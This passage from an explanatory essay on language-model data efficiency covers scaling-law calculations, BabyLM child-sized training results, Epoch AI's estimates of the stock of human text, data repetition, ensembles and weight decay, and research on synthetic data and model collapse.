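With unlimited parameters, the parameter term disappears. A smaller amount of data, D′, then gives the same loss if its data term alone equals that sum:

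B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Solving for the saving gives

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The original constants, before rounding, are α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, which give a data saving of about 8.5-fold. The corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, give about 7.1-fold. Neither saving depends on the computing budget. A model that needed 33 trillion tokens would still need 4 or 5 trillion, over 19,000 times as many as a person encounters. Making the model 20 times larger, to match the brain, would reduce the data it needs by only a little more than fourfold.

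However, these figures apply only to models with the best balance of size and data. Developers often train a smaller model on extra text because it is cheaper to run, and such a model would benefit much more from additional parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, unlimited size would cut the data needed about 78-fold with the original constants and 166-fold with the corrected ones. Even the larger reduction leaves 90 billion tokens, or 450 times the amount a person gets.

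The calculation also assumes that the formula holds far outside the range of the original experiments. Besiroglu and colleagues found that it fit badly in only five cases, all models with fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter. These models had unusually high losses, for unknown reasons, which suggests that the formula overstates the benefit of size when data are scarce. A person has only about 0.000002 tokens per synapse, so the formula is least reliable in the conditions that matter here.

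Another assumption is that the learning method stays the same. A method that got more out of each passage would have different constants, and perhaps a different formula.

Equal loss is also an odd standard for comparing models with people. People are worse than even fairly old language models at guessing the next token, so by that measure an educated adult has learned very little. The calculation shows that, with today's training method, making models larger isn't enough to reach today's loss on the amount of text a person encounters. But the formula doesn't measure in-context learning, so it doesn't show how much data a much larger model would need to learn a new job.

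### Training on a child's share of words

Some researchers give a model only as much language as a child gets and see what it learns. BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard, or to 10 million in a smaller division. Entrants can train their models on the same text up to ten times. The 2026 round added a division for English, Dutch and Chinese, and let models in the other divisions learn from captioned pictures or a teacher model's feedback.

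The main test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score posted by September in the 2026 round was 80.75%, in the 100-million-word division.

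Children have adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words. A model gets close to human performance on basic grammar with about twice as many words, though it is trained on them several times.

Language models trained on limited text do much worse on harder constructions. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, a child moves the second "is", which belongs to the main clause, to the front. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on fewer than 100 million words do barely better than chance at forming questions, and that going from 10 million to 50 million words doesn't help.

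*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, a grammar test. But the entries did worse than both Llama and people on tests of language understanding, and barely beat guessing on a test of everyday knowledge. In the main 100-million-word division, no new entry beat the previous year's winning design overall.

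The organisers also considered testing the models by prompting alone, but decided that such small training sets don't produce reliable in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues cite research which found that the mechanism behind in-context learning develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, 12 to 25 times as much language as Patel's adult has encountered. A model therefore needs a lot of training before it can learn quickly from a prompt.

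The kind of language children hear doesn't seem to explain their advantage. In one experiment Bazin and colleagues review, models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, as models trained on Wikipedia. Arranging the text from easy to hard has not consistently helped either.

Researchers interpret this evidence differently. Wilcox (2025), an assessment by the competition's organisers, concludes from the first round that models can learn robust rules of language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in the way a child plausibly does. Bazin and colleagues stress that consistently high scores across the tests still require more data than a person receives. Both views can be right if a large model needs only a small part of its training text to learn basic grammar, and most of it to learn rare constructions, knowledge and practical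 skills.

### Whether the comparison is fair

There is a good case that the most dramatic comparisons between people and machines are misleading, because the person has years of experience and the machine starts with none. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much that experience helps in a simple video game. Most players assume that ladders are for climbing and spikes are dangerous. When the researchers disguised such objects and added distracting ones, people's average finishing time rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Most of these changes barely affected a learning program that they tested on a smaller game, since it had never relied on such clues.

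A program can also do well without that experience. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system from 2024, beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each, partly by practising inside a model of the game that it had learned. But on Private Eye, which requires long exploration, it scored 100, compared with a human benchmark of about 70,000.

Self-driving cars are also limited by the size of their networks, which have to fit on the car's own computer. Tesla's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses. A network as small as Tesla's may need an enormous amount of data to make up for its size, so the company's huge mileage is weak evidence of how efficiently a larger network could learn to drive.

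But if the teenager's advantage were only experience and a larger brain, a developer could run a general learning program on a large computer, give it years of video, books and virtual worlds, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. Nobody has managed this, although it would probably be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. People who think the comparison is unfair can answer that the missing methods, such as letting a model practise inside its own simulation of the world, are already known in outline and mainly need more computation. Until somebody makes these methods work outside games, the third premise holds for learning to drive.

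It is weaker for work that consists of reading and writing. Developers have already pretrained the models, so what matters is how much additional data the next office job requires. The Kalamang tests suggest that a model can learn something useful from a single book, but CL-bench shows that models still often fail to apply what they have just read.

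## How much human text exists and how far it can be reused

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever told the NeurIPS machine learning conference that the field had reached "peak data". He argued that computing power keeps growing but the supply of text does not, because "we have but one internet". According to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, he called data the fossil fuel of AI and said that pretraining in its current form "will unquestionably end".

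In the same talk, Sutskever expected AI to keep advancing to superintelligence through agents, text written by models, and systems that learn from limited data. He accepts the argument's fourth premise, that human text is finite and mostly used, but rejects its conclusion.

### Estimating the stock

The best-known estimate of how much text there is dates from June 2024. Pablo Villalobos and five co-authors made it for Epoch AI, counting only public text written by people. They took Google's index as a stand-in for the public web and put it at about 250 billion pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

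250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Epoch's published median is a little higher, at 510 trillion, because the team simulated the uncertainty in each number instead of multiplying the central values. The range is 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of that spread comes from uncertainty about the size of the index, which could be from 100 billion to 1,200 billion pages.

Most web text is poor training material. Epoch judged that developers can use 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without making the model much worse. In one experiment that Epoch relied on, ordinary filters removed four-fifths of the text and a second filter removed half of what remained. The model trained on the remaining tenth did best, and adding the removed text back appeared to be no better than repeating that tenth.

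In the last step, Epoch multiplied the filtered stock by a factor of up to five, because a developer can train on the same page several times. For example, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and counting each three times gives 306 trillion. Epoch's published estimate is about 300 trillion "effective" tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

By the arithmetic above, the 300 trillion tokens include roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text. The other two-thirds comes from training on that text more than once, although people often quote the full figure as if it were all distinct.

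As a check, Epoch also estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, and have uploaded about 3,100 trillion in total. That total includes pages that search engines can't reach, so it is an upper bound on the public web. Epoch put video at the equivalent of 1,350 trillion tokens, counting 30 tokens for each second. This is less than three times the text on the indexed web, far below the hundredfold advantage that Logan Zoellner claimed for YouTube in the 2022 debate with Hobson. The ratio depends heavily on how many tokens are counted for each second of video.

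### When developers would use it all

To estimate when training would use up the stock of human text, Epoch averaged two forecasts of demand. The first assumed that training sets would keep growing about 2.4-fold a year, as they had in the past. The largest in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, so four more years of growth at that rate would bring the largest to about 330 trillion.

The second started from computing power. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations for N parameters and D tokens, and the Chinchilla rule calls for 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D/20 and solving for D gives

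D = √(20C/6)

where C is the number of operations. A run of 5 × 10^28 operations would need about 400 trillion tokens, and Epoch expected runs of that size in 2028.

Combining the two, Epoch AI gave an 80% chance that developers would first use the full stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. The date comes sooner if they overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The text would last until 2027 with five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter, and would have run out in 2025 with a hundred times.

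Developers could also keep enlarging their models while the amount of text stays the same. Epoch calculated that this would bring gains equivalent to as much as a hundredfold increase in computation under ordinary scaling, after which the gains would level off. Epoch concluded that developers will probably get round the shortage through synthetic data, other kinds of data or more efficient learning, although its paper is often cited to support the view that data will stop AI.

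### Why the forecast moved by four years

An earlier forecast from the same group was much gloomier. In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues expected high-quality text to run out before 2026, with median dates in 2024, and lower-quality text to run out between 2030 and 2050. They warned that these dates assumed no major progress in data efficiency, an assumption they called unrealistic. In a poll, Epoch staff gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training by 2040.

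Epoch AI explained in 2024 that two findings had changed its forecast. Its 2022 paper had treated high-quality text as a roughly even mix of web pages and curated collections, such as books and scientific papers, totaling about 10 trillion tokens. In 2023, other researchers showed that carefully filtered web text could train better models than curated collections. Because there is far more filtered web text, Epoch raised its estimate fivefold. It then multiplied the estimate by another two to five, based on research on repeating text during training. The result is 100 trillion to 250 trillion tokens, which accounts for most of the increase to the new figure.

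Between the two papers, researchers learned that they could use more of the text they already had, but nobody discovered a large new source of it. The stock in these forecasts therefore depends partly on technique, and a date calculated from it will change whenever the technique improves or an optimistic result about filtering or repetition fails to hold up.

### Training sets in 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek's larger V4 model trained on more than three times the 2022 paper's estimate of the text worth using, but still far less than the 2024 estimate.

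| Model | Year | Training tokens | Share of 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15 trillion | 5% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 5% |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 trillion | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4, larger model | 2026 | 33 trillion | 11% |

If training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, they would have reached about 86 trillion by 2026. Disclosed training sets have grown by about 50% a year. Starting from 33 trillion tokens, a training set would reach 300 trillion in two and a half years at the faster rate and five and a half years at the slower one. Both dates fall within or close to the later part of Epoch's range.

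The developers of these models publish such details, which the leading American companies generally don't. Dwarkesh Patel guessed that the leading models were trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The lower end may be closer, at least for Anthropic. Sam McCandlish gave 10^26 operations as the upper limit for most of the 2026 Claude models. With that much compute, a model that followed the Chinchilla rule would need about 18 trillion tokens by the formula above, and one trained on five times as many tokens per parameter would need about 41 trillion. Anthropic may use quite different ratios, but a single run on 300 trillion tokens looks unlikely with that much compute.

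Sutskever's "we've run out" was therefore too strong if it meant that developers had already used all the public text that could help. It is more defensible as a claim about growth, since Epoch assumed that the web's text grows by 0% to 10% a year, while training sets had been more than doubling each year.

### Text that developers lose and text they could add

Developers do not have permission to collect every page on the web. Many sites now use a file called robots.txt to ask AI companies' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, to stay away. For *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined 14,000 sites to see how these requests affected C4, a widely used collection of web text. Within a year, sites had told AI crawlers not to collect about 5% of C4's text, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. Terms of service restricted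 crawling for 45% of the collection. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, losing 28% of the stock to these restrictions brings its exhaustion forward by only four to five months, and losing 45% by about eight. Copies made before a site restricted access also still exist. The restrictions probably do more damage to quality and coverage, because the sites most likely to refuse include news publishers and busy forums, whose writing is recent and often good. A model trained without them may know much less about recent events.

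Some companies have looked for text offline. According to a federal court ruling of June 2025, Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. At about 100,000 tokens a book, ten million books would add a trillion tokens, or 1% of the distinct web text in the estimate above. Books therefore add little to the total, but they give companies careful, long-form writing on subjects the web covers badly.

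Epoch AI estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion) of private text, and that messaging apps hold about as much again. With a high estimate for the public web, the total could reach 3 quadrillion. This would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. Epoch also doubted that anybody could use all the private text, because training on people's private messages would gravely violate their privacy, the writing is probably worse than ordinary web text, and it is split among rival companies.

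Paying people to write more is impractical at this scale and makes sense only for particular skills. Epoch calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Training on the same text again

An epoch is one complete pass over the training data. Developers once preferred a single epoch, on the reasoning that a model learns less from a page it has already seen. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured how much less in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), with models of up to 9 billion parameters. They summarised the results in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have been as useful as the repeated text:

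effective data = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of extra passes after the first. R* is a constant, estimated at about 15.4, that controls how quickly repetition loses its value.

Four epochs means three repeats after the first pass, so R is 3. Then e^(−3/15.4) is 0.823, and 1 minus that is 0.177. Multiplying by 15.4 gives 2.7, and adding 1 for the first pass gives 3.7. Four passes over a text are therefore worth about as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text.

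| Epochs | Effective data, as a multiple of the distinct text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| No limit | 16.4 |

The fortieth pass through the same data adds only 8% as much as the first. Muennighoff and colleagues' rule of thumb is that repeated data is almost as good as new data for up to four passes and worthless by forty. Epoch's 300 trillion tokens correspond to a little over three passes through 100 trillion, which is within the four-pass range.

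But in this formula effective data can only go up, which is a serious flaw. A model that sees the same passages too often memorises them and gets worse at predicting new ones, which researchers call overfitting. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 300 million parameters repeatedly on 200 million tokens, and its loss on new text eventually rose. They point out that, before fitting the formula, the 2023 analysis had excluded most of the runs in which this happened.

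Several groups proposed replacements in 2026. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, go back to the Chinchilla formula, count repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and then add a penalty. In its simplest form the penalty is

P × R × N/U

where P is a constant and N is the number of parameters. Each extra pass costs more if the model is large compared with the amount of distinct text, because a large model has more room to memorise.

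For 500 million distinct tokens and a budget of 2 × 10^19 operations, the best choice under the 2023 formula is a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs. Under the new formula, it is 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models. The larger one had a lower loss (2.88, against 2.96) and did better on a set of language tests.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly, by finding how much fresh text gave the same loss as each repeated run. A second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as the same amount of fresh text. Repeated tokens were on average worth half as much as fresh ones at four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and at about ten epochs for models trained on 300.

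They also explain why earlier papers disagreed about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. When the text was fixed at one billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of text grew with the model, the best number of epochs stayed near 4 at every size. Both results follow from the ratio N/U in the penalty.

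Showing the model one chunk of text many times in a row worked far worse than going through the whole dataset and then starting again. Computer code stopped being useful after fewer repetitions than ordinary web text, apparently because it is more predictable. This is a problem for developers because code is among the data they value most.

### Scarce text mixed with plentiful text

Few developers repeat all their training data. They are more likely to have plenty of English web text and too little of something else, such as mathematics or Swahili. Chinese is a large example, making up only about a twentieth of the pages in Common Crawl, the public web archive. Much of what Chinese speakers write is in closed apps. On Epoch's figures, a twentieth of Common Crawl's 130 trillion tokens would leave between 0.7 trillion and 2.6 trillion after filtering, a small fraction of what DeepSeek used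 for V4.

Scarce text can be repeated more times when it is mixed with plentiful text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained more than 2,000 models on such mixtures, for example 50 million tokens of German with much more English. A model could train on the scarce text 15 to 20 times before its German stopped improving. The steady supply of new English text apparently kept the model from memorising the German.

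The same researchers tested how strictly to filter web text. They compared the 1% that a quality classifier scored highest, about 26 million tokens, with broader selections. The narrow selection quickly became less useful as training continued. After 30 billion tokens of training, the model that used it had a loss of 2.80, against 2.33 for a model that used text from the next 9% down. How strictly a developer should filter therefore depends on how long they intend to train.

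### Regularisation and ensembles

Kim and colleagues studied how good a model could become with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. They used 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's estimate of all the language a person encounters by the age of 18. With the standard method, adding epochs and parameters improved the model at first but eventually made it worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

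Their first remedy was weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step of training. Training keeps pushing a parameter back up if it helps with many passages, but a parameter that only helps to recall a single odd passage is pushed back less and shrinks. Weight decay is a form of regularisation, the family of techniques Zoellner mentioned in 2022. Almost everybody already used it, but Kim and colleagues found that the usual setting was about 30 times too weak for large models trained on little text. With stronger decay, larger models were again consistently better than smaller ones.

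The second remedy was an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined. Each model trains on the same text from a different random starting point and in a different order, so each makes partly different mistakes. Suppose two models both give the right next word a probability of 50%. The first gives one wrong word 45% and another 5%, and the second reverses those two figures. Kim and colleagues combine models by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities and rescaling so that the total is 100%. The right word then gets 62.5% and the wrong ones 18.75% each. The combined prediction is better than either model's because both models give the right word the same high probability but favor different wrong words.

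They expressed the results as the amount of extra data that the standard method would need to do equally well:

| Method | Data saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09-fold | Trained |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited parameters | 2.29-fold | Extrapolated |
| Five models of 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75-fold | Trained |
| Unlimited models of unlimited size | 5.17-fold | Extrapolated |

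The figure that people quote is 5.17, but nobody has trained that ensemble or ever could. The 3.75-fold saving is the one they achieved.

An ensemble of five models takes five times as much computation to run as one of them. Kim and colleagues avoided most of this extra computation by distillation, which trains a small model on both the original text and text generated by the ensemble. A single model with 300 million parameters trained this way kept 83% of the improvement from an ensemble of eight models of the same size.

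They also tested their methods on a pretrained model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, by training it further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained in the usual way on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. About half of the improvement on 4 billion tokens came from smaller training batches and repeated passes over the data, so some of the gain came from correcting poorly tuned initial training settings.

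In March 2026 the research company Q Labs went further in a public contest to get the lowest loss from 100 million tokens, with no limit on computation. *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total matched the performance that a standard model would normally need a billion tokens to reach, ten times as many. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained on 100 million tokens would have 5 million parameters, so the ensemble was 3,600 times as large.

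A weak comparison can make progress of this kind look larger than it is. In 2025, researchers reported that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words instead of predicting the next one, did better than ordinary models when text was scarce. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced this result in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. When they gave both models strong weight decay, the losses fell to 3.48 and 3.42, which removed the diffusion model's advantage. Hiding some of the input words still helped ordinary models a little, about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text, on top of the gain from weight decay.

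### From millions of tokens to trillions

Kim and colleagues argue that their data savings should last at larger scales. They repeated the work with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and fitted a curve of the form A/D^α + E to each method, where D is the number of tokens. The curves had almost the same exponent α and floor E, and differed mainly in A. If α and E are exactly the same, the better method needs a fixed fraction of the data the other method needs, at any scale.

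Four points per curve is thin evidence for this conclusion, and for the better methods each point is itself an extrapolation to unlimited model size. DeepSeek's training set is also 20,000 times larger than the largest one tested.

Computing power is a more immediate obstacle. The ensemble with the 3.75-fold saving had 7 billion parameters for 200 million tokens, or 35 per token. At that ratio, 33 trillion tokens would require more than 1,100 trillion parameters, over 200 times Patel's estimate for today's leading models. Even a single pass over the text would need about 2 × 10^29 operations, some 2,000 times the upper limit McCandlish gave for most of the 2026 Claude models.

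At the ratios of parameters to tokens that developers use now, these methods have much less overfitting to fix. Overfitting depends on the number of extra passes multiplied by parameters per distinct token. That product is 49 for Kim and colleagues' largest single model, which made eight passes. It would be 0.15 for a model with 5 trillion parameters that made four passes over 100 trillion tokens, and Chai and Xiong's formula predicts that this model's loss would be only 0.003 bits per byte worse than with entirely fresh text. If that holds, a developer could train on the whole usable web four times with almost the same results as on fresh text, and would hardly need stronger weight decay to do it.

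Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that repeated text and text paraphrased by another model become less valuable as models and datasets grow. Extrapolating from their results, they recommend training on the same text for four epochs only for models with around 3 billion parameters, and for fewer epochs for larger models.

The gap between the formulas is enormous at the scale that matters. Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters on 3.6 trillion distinct tokens for 5.5 epochs, about 20 trillion tokens in all. The formulas give these values for the repeated text:

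| Formula | Largest model used for the formula | Equivalent in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 9 billion parameters | 18 trillion |
| Chai and Xiong | 361 million parameters | 12 trillion |
| Qin and colleagues | 600 million parameters | 5 trillion |

Chai and Xiong think the disagreement comes from method. Qin and colleagues inferred the value of repetition from a formula fitted to all their runs, and where the loss curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in the fit becomes a large error in the inferred amount of data. When Chai and Xiong analyzed their own runs that way, the pattern in their direct measurements disappeared, which is a good reason to prefer direct measurement. But Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, which developers use in practice, and the models behind their formula were smaller still. The largest model either group trained had only 2 billion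 parameters.

The dispute affects the date at which text runs out less than one might expect from the table. If repetition multiplied the distinct text by only 1.4 instead of 3, Epoch's estimate of the stock would fall from about 300 trillion to 140 trillion tokens. With training sets growing 2.4-fold a year, that would bring the date forward by less than a year. A fivefold saving in data, if it were affordable at that scale, would delay the date by less than two years. If training sets grew at the slower rate of the published ones, these shifts would be about two years and four years.

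The evidence for the new methods is strongest for small collections, where it doesn't have to be extrapolated to trillions of tokens. A hospital's guidelines, a little-used programming language or the published writing in a minority language may come to no more than a few hundred million tokens, about the size that Kim and colleagues and Q Labs worked with. A developer with only that much text can train several copies of a large model with strong weight decay, and can mix in ordinary text so that the scarce text can be reused more times.

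## Training data written by models

A developer who runs short of human text can have a model write more. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026) reports that models wrote 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in NVIDIA's web collection Nemotron-CC. If the argument's fifth premise is right and nothing can replace human-made data, NVIDIA wasted its effort. Two serious reasons support the premise: a theorem about information, and a series of experiments in which models got worse by training on their own output.

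### Whether a model's output can teach a model anything new

The theorem is called the data processing inequality. Let W be the facts about the world, X the text that people have written about them, and Y the text that a model produces from X. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Y depends on the world only through X, so Y can't contain more information about the world than X does. If no text records how many people live in a certain village, a model that rewrites all the text a thousand times will still produce the right number only by luck.

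Nobody disputes the theorem, but it assumes a reader with unlimited time to think. The statement that 8,051 is 83 times 97 adds no information in the theorem's sense, because the factors follow from the number itself, but it is still useful to someone who has two seconds to find them.

Chess is a larger example. The rules fit on a page and determine every possible game, so a player with unlimited computing power could deduce perfect play from them. But a person who has just learned the rules plays badly. AlphaZero became superhuman by playing an enormous number of games against itself, though those games contained nothing that the rules did not already imply.

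Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make this reply measurable by defining epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. A rough way to estimate it is to plot a model's loss during training and take the area between the curve and its final level. Random text scores close to zero because the loss never falls. Very repetitive text also scores low, because the loss falls to its final level at once.

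The researchers tested the idea with rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With one rule, the models learned the pattern almost immediately. With another, they made no progress because they could not distinguish the result from random data. With a third, the loss kept falling slowly, and the models learned a lot of structure. The three programs that generated the data were almost equally short.

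Computation can therefore create material worth learning from, but it can also create noise. The order of the material matters too. When Finzi and colleagues put the final position of a chess game before the list of moves, prediction was harder and the models learned more structure than when the moves came first. This is a good argument against the claim that synthetic text must be worthless, but it doesn't show that any particular synthetic text is useful. Finzi and colleagues also point out that a model may extract a lot of structure that is irrelevant to the task a developer cares about.

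### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the experimental objection famous. Model collapse is a decline over several generations of models, each trained on the previous one's output. The models first lose rare material, and later their output becomes so uniform that it hardly resembles the original data.

A bell curve shows how this happens. Suppose the whole "model" is a bell curve, described by its mean and its variance, a measure of spread. Draw 100 samples from it, fit a new curve to them, throw the old curve away, and repeat. The samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so their measured variance is on average 99/100 of the true one. After 100 generations the expected variance is

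0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

or 37% of what it was at the start.

This figure applies if the variance is calculated by dividing by the number of samples. Statisticians often divide by one less, in this case 99, a correction that keeps the expected variance the same from one generation to the next. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the curve still collapses, given enough generations. This happens because the random changes in variance multiply, so a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves only 99% of the original. With the correction, a typical run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations, while a minority of runs with unusually large variances keep the average up.

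Rare words and facts disappear first when models train on text written by earlier models. If a word doesn't appear in one generation's text, the next model can't learn it. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) analyses a simple model that learns only how often each word occurs, and proves that a word that occurred λ times in the original text survives k generations with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). A word that occurred 10 times therefore has at least a 63% chance of surviving 10 generations, but the guaranteed minimum falls to about 10% for 100 generations. A word that occurred 1,000 times is almost certain to survive 100 generations.

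The same analysis suggests that collapse is slow when there is a lot of data. With a million samples per generation instead of 100, the bell curve would lose only about 0.01% of its expected variance in 100 generations.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and continued for nine generations. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real articles, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Later models had perplexities 20 to 28 points higher. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each generation's training data, the models got only slightly worse. The researchers generated the text by searching for highly probable continuations, which probably removed unusual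 wording faster than ordinary sampling would have.

### Keeping the real data

In the bell-curve example, each generation's output replaces everything before it. Developers have no reason to do this, because they can keep the web pages they collected years ago. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the old data with adding to it in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They trained a series of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the loss rose and the writing became garbled. One eighth-generation model wrote of "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When they added the new stories to the old ones, the loss stayed level or fell.

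Adding data also makes the training set larger, so in a further test new stories replaced the old ones while the dataset grew just as fast. The models still got worse, but more slowly, so keeping the original stories must have accounted for part of the benefit. However, the error of a model that generated pictures of faces rose slowly even when the original photographs stayed in the training set, and the model stopped producing details such as glasses.

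Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, worked out what happens to the bell curve under the same policy. If every generation adds 100 samples to the pile and fits a curve to all of them, the expected variance settles at

sin(π/√100) / (π/√100) ≈ 0.98

or 98% of the original, although the share of real samples falls towards zero. They also tried keeping everything but training each new model on a random selection of fixed size, as a developer with limited computing power might. The loss was higher than with all the data, but it usually levelled off.

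Web pages collected today mix new human writing with unlabelled model output. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) studied this case for bell curves. They proved that the estimates eventually approach the truth if each new batch contains any constant share of new real data, however small. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the estimates improve at the same rate as with real data alone, apart from a constant factor. Above half, they improve much more slowly. Halving the error takes 32 times as much data if 90% of each batch is synthetic, and about 10^15 times as much if 99% is. A model can therefore avoid collapse and still hardly improve.

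Other theoretical results are less reassuring. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. The results depend on what each analysis assumes about the synthetic data. In Turgeman and Tirer's analysis, the generator improves as real data arrive, so its mistakes shrink. If the synthetic text always has the same flaw, collecting more of it won't remove the flaw.

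Most of these experiments also have a model imitate its training set without guidance or checking, which is the least helpful way to use synthetic data. Developers usually give the model a document written by a person, tell it what to do with the document, and filter the results.

### Rewriting web pages

Rephrasing is the simplest method. A developer gives a model a web page and asks for the same content in another form, such as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. A filter removes failed outputs, and the developer mixes the rest with ordinary web pages. In Tramel's example, the model rewords a sentence about California's electricity in 2019 but keeps the amount generated and the share from solar power.

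The facts stay the same, but the student model may learn them more easily. Each fact appears in several wordings, so memorising one sentence is not enough. Questions and answers are also closer than most web pages to what users will later ask for.

In the largest controlled study, Meta's *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web text with pages that a 7-billion-parameter model had rephrased and with "textbooks" that it had written from outlines.

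| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | No faster |
| One third rephrased, two thirds web | Same loss with 5 to 10 times less training, for large datasets |
| Textbooks only | Notably worse |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web | Worse |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

The mixtures worked much better than either kind of text alone, so the rephrased pages evidently supplemented the web text but could not replace it. It also took less synthetic text to hurt the performance of larger models. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of rephrasing, because the web text was unfiltered. A developer who had already removed the worst pages would gain less from rephrasing.

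Kang and colleagues found that the best share of rephrased text was about 30%, while *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) puts the best synthetic share at 60% to 80%. Much of the difference is probably due to the tests used. Kang and colleagues measured loss on ordinary English text, while the later study used benchmark scores. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues found the same pattern in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026). The best share in their largest experiments was 32% for predicting general web text, but their fitted formula gave 77% for question answering and 100% for mathematics and code.

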